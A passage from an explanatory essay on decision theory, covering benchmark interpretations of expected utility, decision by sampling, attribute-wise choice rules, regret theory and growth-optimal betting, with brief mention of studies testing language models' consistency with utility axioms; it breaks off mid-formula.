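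Budget tests of language models raise the same question of power. Andrews describes a 2023 study in which Yiting Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997, higher than that of human subjects in comparable experiments. But the study used relatively few budgets and tested only whether some utility function fits the choices, a weaker condition than expected utility. Evidence on newer models is mixed. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger models mostly satisfy the expected utility axioms, while Andrews cites stress tests from 2026 that found substantial inconsistency.

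The problem of describing outcomes returns with language models, because they may answer the same question differently when its wording changes. Andrews proposes counting such differences as violations, because the formal choice problem is the same. He also suggests assigning the model a fixed role within each set of questions, since there is no clear reason why answers given in different roles should agree. The observer has to make decisions like these about which differences matter before she can say whether the model's choices fit.

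## Can the chance of beating a benchmark replace utility?

An agent that ranks lotteries by their chance of equalling or beating a benchmark could pass every well-designed test of expected utility without judging how good any outcome is. The benchmark can itself be a lottery, like the earlier one of 50 dollars with probability 0.7 and 100 dollars with probability 0.3. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) shows that for any utility function that meets a few conditions, some benchmark gives the same ranking as expected utility.

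### From a utility function to a benchmark

Take a utility function that never falls as the prizes get better, and rescale it so that the worst prize has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. It then has the form of a *cumulative distribution function*, which gives, for every amount x, the probability that a random quantity is at most x. So there is a random payoff V for which

Pr(V ≤ x) = u(x).

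With a finite list of prizes, the probability that V equals a given prize is that prize's utility minus the utility of the next-worse prize. For 50 dollars this is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, and for 100 dollars it is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

Now let X be the payoff of a lottery, and draw V independently of X. This is independence in the statistical sense, not the axiom. Then

EU(X) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

= p₁Pr(V ≤ x₁) + … + pₙPr(V ≤ xₙ)

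= Pr(X = x₁ and V ≤ x₁) + … + Pr(X = xₙ and V ≤ xₙ)

= Pr(V ≤ X).

The second line replaces each utility with the probability that defines V. The third line holds because the chance that two independent events both occur is the product of their chances. The lottery yields only one of its outcomes, so the terms add up to the chance that X is at least as high as V.

| Option | Chance of at least 50 | Chance of 100 | Chance of meeting the benchmark |
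|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of 100 dollars | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Coin flip between 50 dollars and the 60% chance | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| 80% chance of 50 dollars with a 10% chance of 100 | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| 50 dollars for sure | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 75% chance of 100 dollars | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The last column is 0.7 times the second column plus 0.3 times the third. It matches the expected utilities, although it averages over the possible benchmarks and the usual calculation averages over the outcomes.

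The utility function must not fall as prizes improve, because a fall would give V a negative probability. Agents who dislike money still fit, since Castagnoli and Li Calzi also let the agent compare prizes by preference instead of size. The traveller who puts Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff in utility has a benchmark that is Bangkok with probability 3/4 and Cardiff with probability 1/4.

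The function must also have an upper and a lower limit. Bernoulli's logarithm has neither, but an observer can restrict it to a range of wealth, say from 20 to 120 dollars. V then has about a 39% chance of lying between 20 and 40 dollars, and the same chance of lying between 40 and 80. Castagnoli and Li Calzi point out that Bayesian statisticians use such distributions for a quantity whose scale they know nothing about.

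With infinitely many prizes, the function must not jump immediately above an amount. Suppose an agent counts every sum above 50 dollars as enough, but not 50 dollars itself. V would then have to be the smallest sum above 50 dollars, which doesn't exist.

### Choosing with ten remembered payoffs

An agent could carry out this procedure from memory. Suppose it remembers ten payoffs, seven of 50 dollars and three of 100 dollars. If every probability in a lottery is a multiple of 5%, the agent can treat the lottery as twenty equally likely tickets. It compares each ticket's prize with each remembered payoff, making 200 comparisons in all, and counts how often the prize is at least as large as the payoff.

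Fifty dollars for sure scores 140, because each of its twenty tickets matches or beats seven of the ten payoffs. A 60% chance of 100 dollars scores 120, because twelve tickets match or beat all ten payoffs and the other eight match or beat none. A 75% chance scores 150. The agent takes the option with the highest score. It must be able to count and to tell which of two payoffs is larger, but it doesn't have to judge how much better 100 dollars is than 50.

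If the agent drew a few comparisons at random instead of making all 200, its choices would vary. Suppose it draws one ticket from each option and one remembered payoff, and tosses a coin if both tickets succeed or both fail. It would then choose 50 dollars over the 60% chance only 55% of the time. If it repeated the draw 100 times and picked the option with more successes, it would choose the 50 dollars about 93% of the time.

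The agent can also use the list to evaluate prizes that aren't on it. Eighty dollars beats the seven payoffs of 50 and none of the others, so the agent finds it exactly as good as 50 dollars. The calculator with three stored utilities can't evaluate 80 dollars, because none of those utilities is for that amount.

Experience can change the agent's choices. If it adds two more payoffs of 100 dollars to the list, 50 dollars matches or beats only 7 payoffs out of 12, or 58%, so the agent prefers the 60% chance. Its choices satisfy the axioms both before and after the change, but no single utility function fits a record that includes both choices.

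### Decision by sampling

Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, propose that people do something similar. In their theory, people value an amount by its rank among others that come to mind. They have no internal scale of value and judge only which of two amounts is larger. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* gives the example of someone with £1, £2 and £7 in mind. An offer of £5 beats two of the three, so its value is 2/3. If £6 had come to mind instead of £2, its value would have been 1/3.

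The theory offers a reason for the shape of Bernoulli's curve. Stewart and colleagues examined a year of payments into accounts at a large British bank and found many more small payments than large ones. Far more of these payments fall between nothing and £500 than between £500 and £1,000, so £1,000 has less than twice the rank of £500. Payments out of the accounts were slightly more concentrated on small amounts, which would make a loss seem larger than an equal gain. However, bank records are only a stand-in for the payments people remember. The calculation also assumes that people recall payments at random, which Stewart and colleagues themselves think is probably wrong.

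Decision by sampling differs from expected utility because people rank probabilities as well as prizes. *Choice Rules and Accumulator Networks* describes a version in which a person picks one attribute of an option, compares it with a remembered value, gives the option a point if the attribute is better, and repeats. The points for prize and probability are added, whereas expected utility multiplies a prize's utility by its probability.

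Adding can violate independence. Suppose someone checks prize and probability equally often, and remembers the same ten payoffs as before and probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a prize counts as beating a remembered payoff that it equals, the scores are as follows.

| Option | Prize rank plus probability rank | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars for sure | 0.7 + 1 = 1.7 | 0.70 |
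| 60% chance of 100 dollars | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 0.60 |
| 10% chance of 50 dollars | 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 6% chance of 100 dollars | 1 + 0.06 = 1.06 | 0.06 |

This person takes the sure 50 dollars but switches to the 100-dollar prize when both chances are ten times smaller. This is the common ratio effect, and it appears here even though the remembered probabilities are evenly spread. Stewart and colleagues think the probabilities people remember are unevenly spread. They counted how often 71 phrases for probability, such as "impossible" and "likely", occur in about 100 million words of English, and found that people mention very small and very large chances most. Their theory predicts that people overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones as a result.

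The other departure is that the remembered sample changes from one occasion to the next, so people need not have a stable ranking. Ungemach and colleagues found that amounts people happened to encounter changed their later choices, as the theory predicts.

### What the benchmark could be

The theorem guarantees that a suitable benchmark V exists, but an agent using it needs a reason to care about beating it. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that V could be what the agent would get by opting out, such as the wages a student could have earned instead of taking part in an experiment. V could also be a threshold the agent wants to reach without knowing exactly where it lies. Or it could be a standard of what is fair to expect, learned from the gambles open to someone in the agent's position. For a very poor person, these include bingo but may not include casino games, because they may be unable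 to afford the entrance fee.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi admit that "none of these interpretations seem completely convincing to us", though they find them more illuminating than the usual intuitions about utility. Their doubts seem justified, because someone who compares a gamble with the wages she gave up would normally care how far she falls short, not just whether she does.

The uncertain threshold is the most natural of the three, at least for some decisions. Suppose the traveller who earlier needed exactly 50 dollars for a ticket home now thinks the fare is 50 dollars with probability 0.7 and 100 dollars with probability 0.3. She still has no other use for money, so the chance that a lottery meets the benchmark is her chance of getting home, which is all she cares about. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extend the idea to agents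 who have to supply their own probabilities. They show that such an agent, if she satisfies the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, maximises the probability of meeting an uncertain target.

The benchmark also offers a new way to interpret *risk aversion*, the preference for a sure sum over a gamble with the same average payoff. A risk-averse agent has a concave utility function, so the benchmark V is more likely to be low than high. If an agent maximised average money, the benchmark would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 dollars, and 50 dollars would meet it half the time. For the agent in the example, 50 dollars meets it 70% of the time. Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe the risk-averse agent as a pessimist who believes in Murphy's Law.

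But expecting a low benchmark V is pessimistic if V is what the agent would get by opting out, and optimistic if V is the fare home. The traveller doesn't need to gamble for 100 dollars because she thinks 50 will probably be enough. Both agents have the same utility function, so the pessimism comes from the interpretation of V, not from the mathematics.

If the benchmark is most often close to the agent's current wealth, the utility function is S-shaped, concave for gains and convex for losses. Psychologists have often found this shape when people think in terms of gains and losses, and Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest such a benchmark as an explanation. They do not measure anyone's benchmark, so the explanation is a conjecture.

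### Has utility been removed or renamed?

The distribution of V and the rescaled utility function are the same function, so no choice between lotteries could show which one the agent uses. As a description of the agent's choices, the benchmark therefore only renames utility. LiCalzi later called the target procedure "normatively and observationally equivalent" to expected utility, and described the change as one of language.

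Castagnoli and Li Calzi nevertheless claim that the new language clears up a puzzle. Any function that keeps the prizes in order can represent the agent's ranking of sure prizes, but only rescalings of u can represent its ranking of lotteries. In their account, the agent only judges which of two payoffs is better, and the finer measurement comes from the probability that the lottery's payoff is the better one. Squaring every dollar amount in both the lotteries and the remembered list would leave every comparison unchanged.

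This is a fair account of what the agent has to do, but the proportion of seven 50s to three 100s still contains the information about where 50 dollars lies between 0 and 100. The probabilities of V also depend on which prizes are included. Suppose we add a prize of 200 dollars, and the agent finds 100 dollars as good as an 80% chance of it. The benchmark becomes 50 dollars with probability 0.56, 100 with probability 0.24 and 200 with probability 0.2, although the agent's choices among the original lotteries are the same as before.

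The benchmark can explain more about how an agent chooses than a utility function does. The traveller's 0.7 is a belief about fares, so she would revise it if she saw a price list. The agent with the remembered payoffs would revise its 0.7 after a run of large wins. A utility function fitted to past choices would not predict either change. Even so, both agents compute a value for each option.

Bordley and Kirkwood (2004), in *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets*, find the language of targets more natural than utility for some decisions with several objectives. But setting a separate target for each objective can fail when meeting any one of them is enough. Suppose the traveller can get home with either enough money or a car, and the benchmark has a separate requirement for each. If money alone always meets the benchmark, then the benchmark never requires a car, and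 if a car alone always meets it, then it never requires money. Having neither would therefore meet it too. Castagnoli and Li Calzi handle such cases with a weaker test, which an option passes if it meets the requirement on at least one attribute.

### When the benchmark depends on the options

The derivation assumed that V is independent of the lottery. Without this assumption, two options with the same probabilities can have different chances of meeting the benchmark. For example, an option that yields 100 dollars with probability 0.3 and 50 dollars otherwise has an expected utility of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.79.

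| When the option pays 100 dollars | Chance of meeting the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Exactly when the benchmark is 100 | 100% |
| Independently of the benchmark | 79% |
| Only when the benchmark is 50 | 70% |

No utility function over the three prizes can reproduce these differences, because expected utility depends only on the probabilities of the prizes, which are the same in every row. Yet the traveller would be right to care about the differences, because if the fare is her benchmark, the option in the first row pays extra exactly when tickets are expensive and always gets her home.

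An option can even have a higher chance of beating the benchmark than one that gives a better chance of reaching every amount. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and Generalized Stochastic Precedence* (De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino, 2013) gives an example with five independent draws from the same continuous distribution. The benchmark is the smaller of the first two draws. One option pays the larger of those two, and the other pays the largest of the remaining three. The second option gives a better chance of reaching every amount, but it falls short of the benchmark one time in ten, while the first never does.

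In *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) identify the axioms behind this more general procedure. Their example is Julia, who chooses investments to maximise her chance of having enough money in retirement. The investments' returns depend on the state of the economy, and her needs also depend on matters such as her health. They assume that her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, that she prefers more money in every state she considers possible, and that there are at least three such states. They prove that she then ranks investments by their chance of beating some benchmark, possibly correlated with the investments, if and only if her preferences satisfy the *sure-thing principle*. This principle says that if two options pay the same whenever a certain event does not occur, changing that shared payoff must not change which option she prefers.

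The sure-thing principle resembles the independence axiom, but it lets the value of money vary with the state, so each state has its own utility function. To get ordinary expected utility, and with it an independent benchmark, Castagnoli and LiCalzi replace the principle with a stronger axiom, *tradeoff consistency*. Roughly, if two improvements in payoff are worth the same to the agent in one event, they must be worth the same in every other event.

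The traveller shows what the stronger axiom excludes. When the fare is 50 dollars, a rise from 50 to 100 dollars and a rise from 100 to 150 are both worth nothing to her. When the fare is 100, the first rise gets her home and the second is still worth nothing. (Her all-or-nothing needs fall outside the theorem itself, which requires more money always to be better.)

The benchmark might also shift with the quality of the lotteries on offer. LiCalzi uses such a shift, instead of distorted probabilities, to explain the Allais choices. Suppose the benchmark is either 100 million or 500 million francs. If it is 100 million with probability 0.95 in the first question, A meets it 95% of the time and B 94.6%. If that probability falls to 0.8 in the second question, C meets the benchmark 8.8% of the time and D 10%. The agent therefore chooses A and D. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the benchmark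 might move this way because people expect a lower benchmark when the lottery is more attractive, as in the advice to hope for the best and prepare for the worst. This is plausible, but an observer who may choose a new benchmark for every question can explain almost any answer, just as she could by inventing a new kind of regret.

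## Can an agent compare options without valuing either one?

An agent that uses a benchmark still scores each option. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (Piantadosi and Hayden, 2015) describes a rule that doesn't require scores. It applies to a choice between two gambles that each offer one prize and otherwise nothing. The agent checks whether the gambles differ more in their chances of winning or in their prizes, and takes the gamble that is better in that respect.

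### The relative-difference rule

To compare a difference in probability with a difference in money, the agent needs a measure without units. Piantadosi and Hayden use the *relative difference*, which is the gap between two numbers divided by their average. The agent then follows four steps:

1. Work out the relative difference between the two probabilities.
2. Work out the relative difference between the two prizes.
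3. Pick the attribute (probability or prize) with the larger relative difference.
4. Choose the gamble that is better on that attribute.

Suppose the agent must choose between 50 dollars for sure and a 60% chance of 100 dollars. The probabilities are 1 and 0.6, so their relative difference is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The relative difference between the prizes is 50/75, or about 0.67. Because the prizes differ more than the probabilities, the agent chooses the option with the larger prize, the 60% chance of 100 dollars. This option also has the higher average payoff, 60 dollars against 50.

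The rule always picks the gamble with the higher product of probability and prize. To prove this, let P be the average of the two probabilities and R the average of the two prizes. We can then write the first gamble's probability and prize as P + p and R + r, and the second gamble's as P − p and R − r, where p and r may be negative. The first gamble has the higher product when

(P + p)(R + r) > (P − p)(R − r).

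Multiplying out and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves pR + rP > 0. Dividing by PR and doubling gives

2p/P + 2r/R > 0.

The absolute values of these two terms are the relative differences in probability and in prize. If both terms are positive, the first gamble is better on both attributes, so the agent chooses it. If the terms have opposite signs, their sum has the sign of the one with the larger absolute value, so the agent only needs to know which relative difference is larger. If the terms cancel, the products are equal and the agent may take either gamble.

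Comparing ratios would give the same result, because the relative difference between two numbers rises with the ratio of the larger to the smaller. In the example, 100 dollars is twice 50 dollars, but a 100% chance is only about 1.67 times a 60% chance.

### Putting utilities in place of prizes

The agent in the running example doesn't maximise average money. Piantadosi and Hayden adapt the rule to such agents by replacing each prize with a transformed value, here its utility. The proof is the same, with utilities of 0.7 and 1 in place of 50 and 100 dollars.

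| Offered against 50 dollars for sure | Relative difference in probability | Relative difference in utility | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of 100 dollars | 0.50 | 0.35 | 50 dollars |
| 70% chance of 100 dollars | 0.35 | 0.35 | Either |
| 75% chance of 100 dollars | 0.29 | 0.35 | 75% chance |

The agent chooses by probability in the first row and by prize in the last. Its choices match those of the calculator that works out expected utilities. They also stay the same if we divide both probabilities by ten, which leaves the relative difference between them unchanged. The person who added ranks in decision by sampling changed their choice in that case.

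The rule needs a utility scale on which winning nothing has a utility of 0. Setting the utilities of the worst and best prizes at 1 and 5, instead of 0 and 1, doesn't change the calculator's choices. But 50 dollars then has a utility of 3.8, and its relative difference from 5 is only 0.27. That is less than 0.29, so an agent following the rule would wrongly take 50 dollars over the 75% chance.

Piantadosi and Hayden call the rule "utility-free" because they reserve the word *utility* for the value of a whole option. The name is fair in that sense, because a relative difference measures how far apart two gambles are on one attribute, not which is better overall, and the agent never assigns a number to "50 dollars for sure" or "a 60% chance of 100 dollars". But the agent still uses the 0.7 and the 1, which are utilities of outcomes.

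The agent could try to do without these as well, by remembering only how pairs of prizes compare. Suppose it treats 100 dollars as worth 1.43 times as much as 50, and 200 dollars as worth 1.25 times as much as 100. To be consistent, it must treat 200 dollars as worth 1.79 times as much as 50. If it has stored 1.5 instead, its preferences form a cycle: it prefers a 72% chance of 100 dollars over 50 for sure, a 60% chance of 200 over the 72% chance of 100, and 50 for sure over the 60% chance of 200. Consistent ratios avoid such cycles, but anyone who has them can set the value of one prize at 1 and calculate the utilities of the others.

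### Comparing attribute by attribute

The psychologist Amos Tversky had already distinguished these two ways of choosing in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He called it "horizontal" processing when someone values each option as a whole and then compares the totals, and "vertical" processing when she compares the options one attribute at a time and then combines the results. He thought the way information is displayed affects which method people use. Voters will tend to value political candidates separately if each candidate presents a whole programme in turn, but will tend to compare them issue by issue if the candidates debate one issue at a time.

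Tversky gave several reasons why vertical processing, which compares options one attribute at a time, may be easier than valuing each option separately. If one option is slightly better on every attribute, comparing attributes makes this obvious, while separate valuations can easily miss it. Someone choosing between two houses can let one house's advantage in style cancel the other's similar advantage in location, and then only has to decide whether the larger house is worth the extra money. It is also simpler to compare two candidates' intelligence than to judge the combined effect of one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability.

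Both methods lead to the same choices whenever an option's value is a sum of contributions from its attributes, or any increasing function g of such a sum:

U(x) = g(f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)).

Since g preserves order, x is at least as good as y exactly when

[f₁(x₁) − f₁(y₁)] + … + [fₙ(xₙ) − fₙ(yₙ)] ≥ 0.

The agent can work out each bracket from a single attribute and add up the results. Piantadosi and Hayden credit this rearrangement to Tversky and add the function g, which extends it to products because the logarithm of a product is a sum. When the agent compares 50 dollars with the 60% chance, the logarithms differ by 0.51 for probability and −0.36 for utility. The total is positive, so the agent takes the 50 dollars. With the 75% chance, the total is 0.29 − 0.36, which is negative, so the agent takes the chance.

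With only two attributes, the larger difference determines the sign of the sum, so the agent can ignore the smaller one. With three or more, this shortcut can fail. Suppose the agent must choose between an 80% chance of 50 dollars today and a 65% chance of 100 dollars after a delay that reduces the value of any prize by a fifth. If the utilities of the prizes are 0.7 and 1, the relative differences are 0.21 in probability, 0.35 in utility and 0.22 for the delay. An agent that went by the largest difference would take the later gamble, but the earlier one has the higher value, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 compared with 0.65 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.52. Piantadosi and Hayden say that their one-attribute rule has an equivalent for any number of attributes, but their equations show only that the agent can add up the differences.

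Some values don't have this additive form. Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, gives the example of a lottery ticket whose value is the probability of winning times the prize, minus the ticket's price. Padoa-Schioppa also objects that flavours have no common scale. Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Response*, reply that most models of choice already assume such a scale.

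### Comparing state by state

Many lotteries have more than one prize, so they don't have a single probability and a single prize to compare. The agent can still compare them piece by piece if one random draw determines what both options pay. Each possible result of the draw is a *state*, and the states take the place of attributes. If option x pays xₛ in state s, which has probability pₛ, and option y pays yₛ, then

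EU(x) − EU(y) = p₁[u(x₁) − u(y₁)] + … + pₙ[u(xₙ) − u(yₙ)].

This only rearranges the two sums, so it holds for any lotteries. For example, we can use 100 numbered tickets to compare two lotteries. The first is a coin flip between 50 dollars and a 60% chance of 100 dollars. The second gives an 80% chance of 50 dollars and a 10% chance of 100 dollars.

| Tickets | Coin flip pays | Other lottery pays | Difference in utility, times probability |
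|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 11–30 | 100 | 50 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| 31–80 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 81–90 | 0 | 50 | −0.7 × 0.1 = −0.07 |
| 91–100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is −0.01, so the agent takes the other lottery, which has the higher expected utility (0.66 against 0.65). The agent never calculates either of these expected utilities, and it can ignore the 70 tickets on which both options pay the same. If the options had prices, the agent could subtract each option's price from its payoff in every state, so the method also works for Padoa-Schioppa's lottery tickets.

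It also doesn't matter which tickets carry which prizes. If we moved the coin flip's 100-dollar prizes to tickets 71–100 and rearranged its other prizes to fit, the individual differences would change, but their total would still be −0.01.

### When large differences count for more

People may not give every difference its proportionate weight. They might ignore a small difference altogether, or care more about one large difference than about several small ones that add up to the same amount. Tversky's *additive difference model* allows for this by transforming each difference before adding it. The agent finds x at least as good as y when

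φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)) ≥ 0,

where each φ is a continuous, increasing function, and reversing the sign of a difference reverses the sign of the result.

Tversky proved that, with three or more attributes, these preferences are transitive only if every φ multiplies its difference by a constant. In that case the agent makes the same choices as one that values each option separately. With two attributes, the preferences are transitive as long as both functions are the same apart from a change of unit. The relative-difference rule meets this weaker condition. A relative difference never exceeds 2, however large the ratio between the two numbers, so the rule compresses large differences between logarithms, but it does so in the same way for probabilities and prizes. If an agent added a third relative difference, say for delay, its preferences would violate transitivity for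 some options.

In an extreme case, an agent ignores any difference below a threshold. Tversky offered choices among five gambles, whose chances of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. He showed the probabilities as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. After a preliminary session with 18 Harvard undergraduates, he selected eight who seemed likely to choose intransitively. Six did so in the main experiment, five of them to a statistically significant degree. They tended to choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the series, but the better chance of winning when the gambles were far apart. The relative-difference rule, applied to the dollar amounts, would have picked the better chance every time.

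Because Tversky selected his subjects, the experiment can't show how common such cycles are. Researchers also dispute whether the subjects' preferences were really intransitive. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders his data together with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concludes that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity is lacking.

### Regret

Regret theory, which David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, applies the same idea to states. After the draw, the agent compares what it got with what the other option would have given it. It regrets large missed gains disproportionately, and it anticipates this regret when it chooses.

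Suppose there are three equally likely states, and three options that pay the following amounts in dollars.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Y | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Z | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Each option gives a one-third chance of each prize, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. Compared with Y, option X is behind by 0.7 in the first state and by 0.3 in the second, and ahead by 1 in the third, so the differences add up to zero. An agent that squares each difference and keeps its sign before adding gets −0.49 − 0.09 + 1 = 0.42, so it prefers X to Y. By the same arithmetic, it prefers Y to Z and Z to X. This cycle exposes it to the money pump, even though all three options are the same lottery.

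Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) conclude in *Transitive regret* that even a subtler form of regret could not avoid such cycles without reducing to expected utility. Their definition of regret-based preferences is broader than Tversky's sum. A function measures the agent's regret or satisfaction in each state, and the agent may combine these amounts with their probabilities in any continuous way. If its preferences are also complete, transitive and continuous, and it prefers more money to less, it must maximise expected utility.

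This result relies on transitivity for much of what the von Neumann–Morgenstern proof got from independence. A state in which both options pay the same causes no regret, whatever they pay, so changing the shared payoff can't alter the choice. Anyone who compares options by regret therefore satisfies the sure-thing principle.

In *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, Chang and Liu (2024) found a gap in the proof. A preliminary step is meant to establish that the agent must be indifferent between options with the same probabilities, but its stated conditions don't include completeness. An agent that ranks no options, not even an option against itself, meets those conditions without being indifferent between any options. The counterexamples show that this step needs completeness too, but they don't refute the main theorem, which already assumes it.

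The theorem also assumes that the agent compares payoffs within the same state. *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2014) considers an agent that compares each outcome with everything the other lottery might have paid. If the lotteries are independent, this agent can have transitive preferences without maximising expected utility. Its preferences can, for instance, satisfy *betweenness* but not independence. Betweenness requires that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both or worse than both.

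### More than two options

The proof of the relative-difference rule covers only two gambles, and the obvious extension to three fails. Suppose the agent can have 50 dollars for sure, a 60% chance of 100 or a 75% chance of 100. To extend the rule, it might divide the gap between the highest and lowest values on each attribute by the average of all three values. This gives 0.51 for probability and 0.33 for utility, so the agent would choose by probability and take the 50 dollars, even though the 75% chance has the highest expected utility. The error arises because including the 60% chance, the worst option, widens the gap in probability.

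Piantadosi and Hayden leave open whether models that value each option have a utility-free equivalent for larger menus. Such models seem to have one if the agent may take the options two at a time. The agent compares the first two, keeps the better one, compares that with the third, and so on. In the example, 50 dollars beats the 60% chance and then loses to the 75% chance. A menu of n options takes n − 1 comparisons, and the agent ends up with the option with the highest expected utility, whatever order the options come in.

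The order of comparisons is irrelevant only because the pairwise choices are transitive. The agent that squares its differences also ends up with one option, but which one depends on the pair it compares first. If it starts with X and Y, it keeps X and then gives it up for Z. If it starts with Y and Z, it keeps Y and then gives it up for X. Whoever sets the order can therefore get it to choose any of the three.

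## What keeps choices within the axioms if the agent has no utility function?

An agent that compares options piece by piece still relies on stored numbers, such as 0.7 for 50 dollars. Its choices fit expected utility because those numbers stay the same from one choice to the next. Without them, something else has to stop the choices from conflicting. The agent could treat its past choices as binding, or it could follow a rule, such as one about the growth of its wealth, that happens to agree with a utility function. It could also give up any way of choosing that is certain to lose money, though philosophers dispute whether this would make its choices satisfy the axioms.

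### Following precedent

Fishburn's condition, which tells an observer whether a utility function fits a finite record, can also serve as a rule for making choices. The agent keeps a list of differences, each of them a lottery it chose minus the lottery it rejected. When it has to choose between two new lotteries p and q, it follows three steps:

1. If p − q is a sum of past differences, each multiplied by a number that isn't negative, take p.
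2. If q − p is such a sum, take q.
3. Otherwise take either one, and add the new difference to the list.

The first two steps apply Lim and Strzalecki's strong independence axiom to one choice at a time. The rule is constructed from the theorem and is not an account of how people or animals choose.

Every finite record that the agent produces in this way fits expected utility. The first choice can't cause a conflict, because the two lotteries differ and their difference is therefore not zero. Suppose the record fits up to some point and the next choice, with difference d, spoils the fit. By Fishburn's condition, some weighted average of the differences is then zero:

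w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ + wd = 0.

The weight w must be positive, because the earlier differences have no weighted average of zero among themselves. Dividing by w gives

−d = (w₁/w)d₁ + … + (wₙ/w)dₙ.

So the opposite choice was a sum of the required kind, and the rule would have made the agent take it. The first two steps can't both apply either, because adding the two sums would again give zero.

Suppose the agent has already taken 50 dollars over a 60% chance of 100 dollars, and a 75% chance of 100 over 50 dollars. Subtracting the rejected option's probabilities of (0, 50, 100) from the chosen option's gives (−0.4, 1, −0.6) and (0.25, −1, 0.75). The agent now chooses between 50 dollars and a 50% chance of 100. The difference is (−0.5, 1, −0.5), which is 5/3 of the first past difference plus 2/3 of the second, so the agent must take the 50 dollars to follow precedent. For 50 dollars against a 68%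 chance of 100, the difference in either direction is not a sum of positive multiples of the past differences, so the agent may toss a coin.

Two agents with the same two precedents can therefore come to choose differently. If one takes 50 dollars and the other takes the 68% chance, the utility of 50 dollars lies between 0.68 and 0.75 for the first and between 0.60 and 0.68 for the second. Each agent's answer then settles some of its later choices.

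| Later choice | Agent that took 50 dollars | Agent that took the 68% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars, or a 64% chance of 100 | Must take 50 dollars | Open |
| 50 dollars, or a 72% chance of 100 | Open | Must take the 72% chance |
| Coin flip between 50 dollars and a 60% chance of 100, or an 80% chance of 50 with a 10% chance of 100 | Must take the second lottery | Open |

With three prizes, the agent only has to remember the two choices that set the tightest limits. A sceptic could call those limits a rough utility, but they needn't reflect how much the agent likes 50 dollars. An agent that tossed a coin whenever its earlier choices left a case open could, after enough questions, end up with a utility for 50 dollars as precise as any other agent's.

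The rule has drawbacks. With many prizes, the agent has to solve a linear programme to find out whether its past choices determine a new one. A careless early choice permanently constrains later ones, and if the agent deletes old entries from its record, its new choices may conflict with the deleted ones.

Continuity can also fail if the choices never end. If the agent has compared 50 dollars with every possible chance of 100 dollars, it switches from the 50 dollars to the chance at some point, say 70%. Its rule doesn't allow ties, so it also took one or the other at exactly 70%, and no chance of 100 dollars is exactly as good to it as 50 dollars. A new agent with an empty list could even reproduce the lexicographic ranking, which puts 50 dollars above every chance of 100 dollars that falls short of certainty. After any finite number of choices, both agents' records fit the axioms.

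### Maximising growth

In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) consider a fair coin toss that multiplies the agent's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. On average this multiplies wealth by 1.05. But one head and one tail multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical growth factor per toss is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95.

If an agent starts with 100 dollars and makes this bet 100 times, its average final wealth is about 13,150 dollars because of a few enormous winnings. With 50 heads and 50 tails, the agent ends up with 52 cents. It needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, which happens about 14% of the time.

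Now suppose the agent ranks bets by this long-run growth factor. For a bet that multiplies wealth by x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the factor is the geometric mean

G = x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × … × xₙ^pₙ,

and its logarithm is

log G = p₁log x₁ + p₂log x₂ + … + pₙlog xₙ.

Taking logarithms preserves the order of positive numbers, so the agent ranks the bets exactly as someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility does. It could do this by imagining a long series of each bet and seeing which one leaves it richer, without taking logarithms or having any view about how useful money is.

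If this agent starts with 20 dollars, like the person on Bernoulli's curve, it also makes the choices of the running example. The geometric mean of its final wealth is about 59 dollars for the 60% chance of 100, 70 for the sure 50 dollars and 77 for the 75% chance. If its wealth grew to 1,000 dollars, it would choose the 60% chance over the sure 50 dollars. An observer who listed only the prizes would record a conflict with its earlier choice, but a single logarithmic function of final wealth fits both choices.

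Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how much such an agent should bet. His gambler receives tips over an unreliable wire and can bet at even money. Suppose the tips are right 60% of the time. Staking everything on each tip gives the highest average wealth, but the gambler has only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten bets. If he stakes a fraction f of his wealth, his growth rate is

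0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f),

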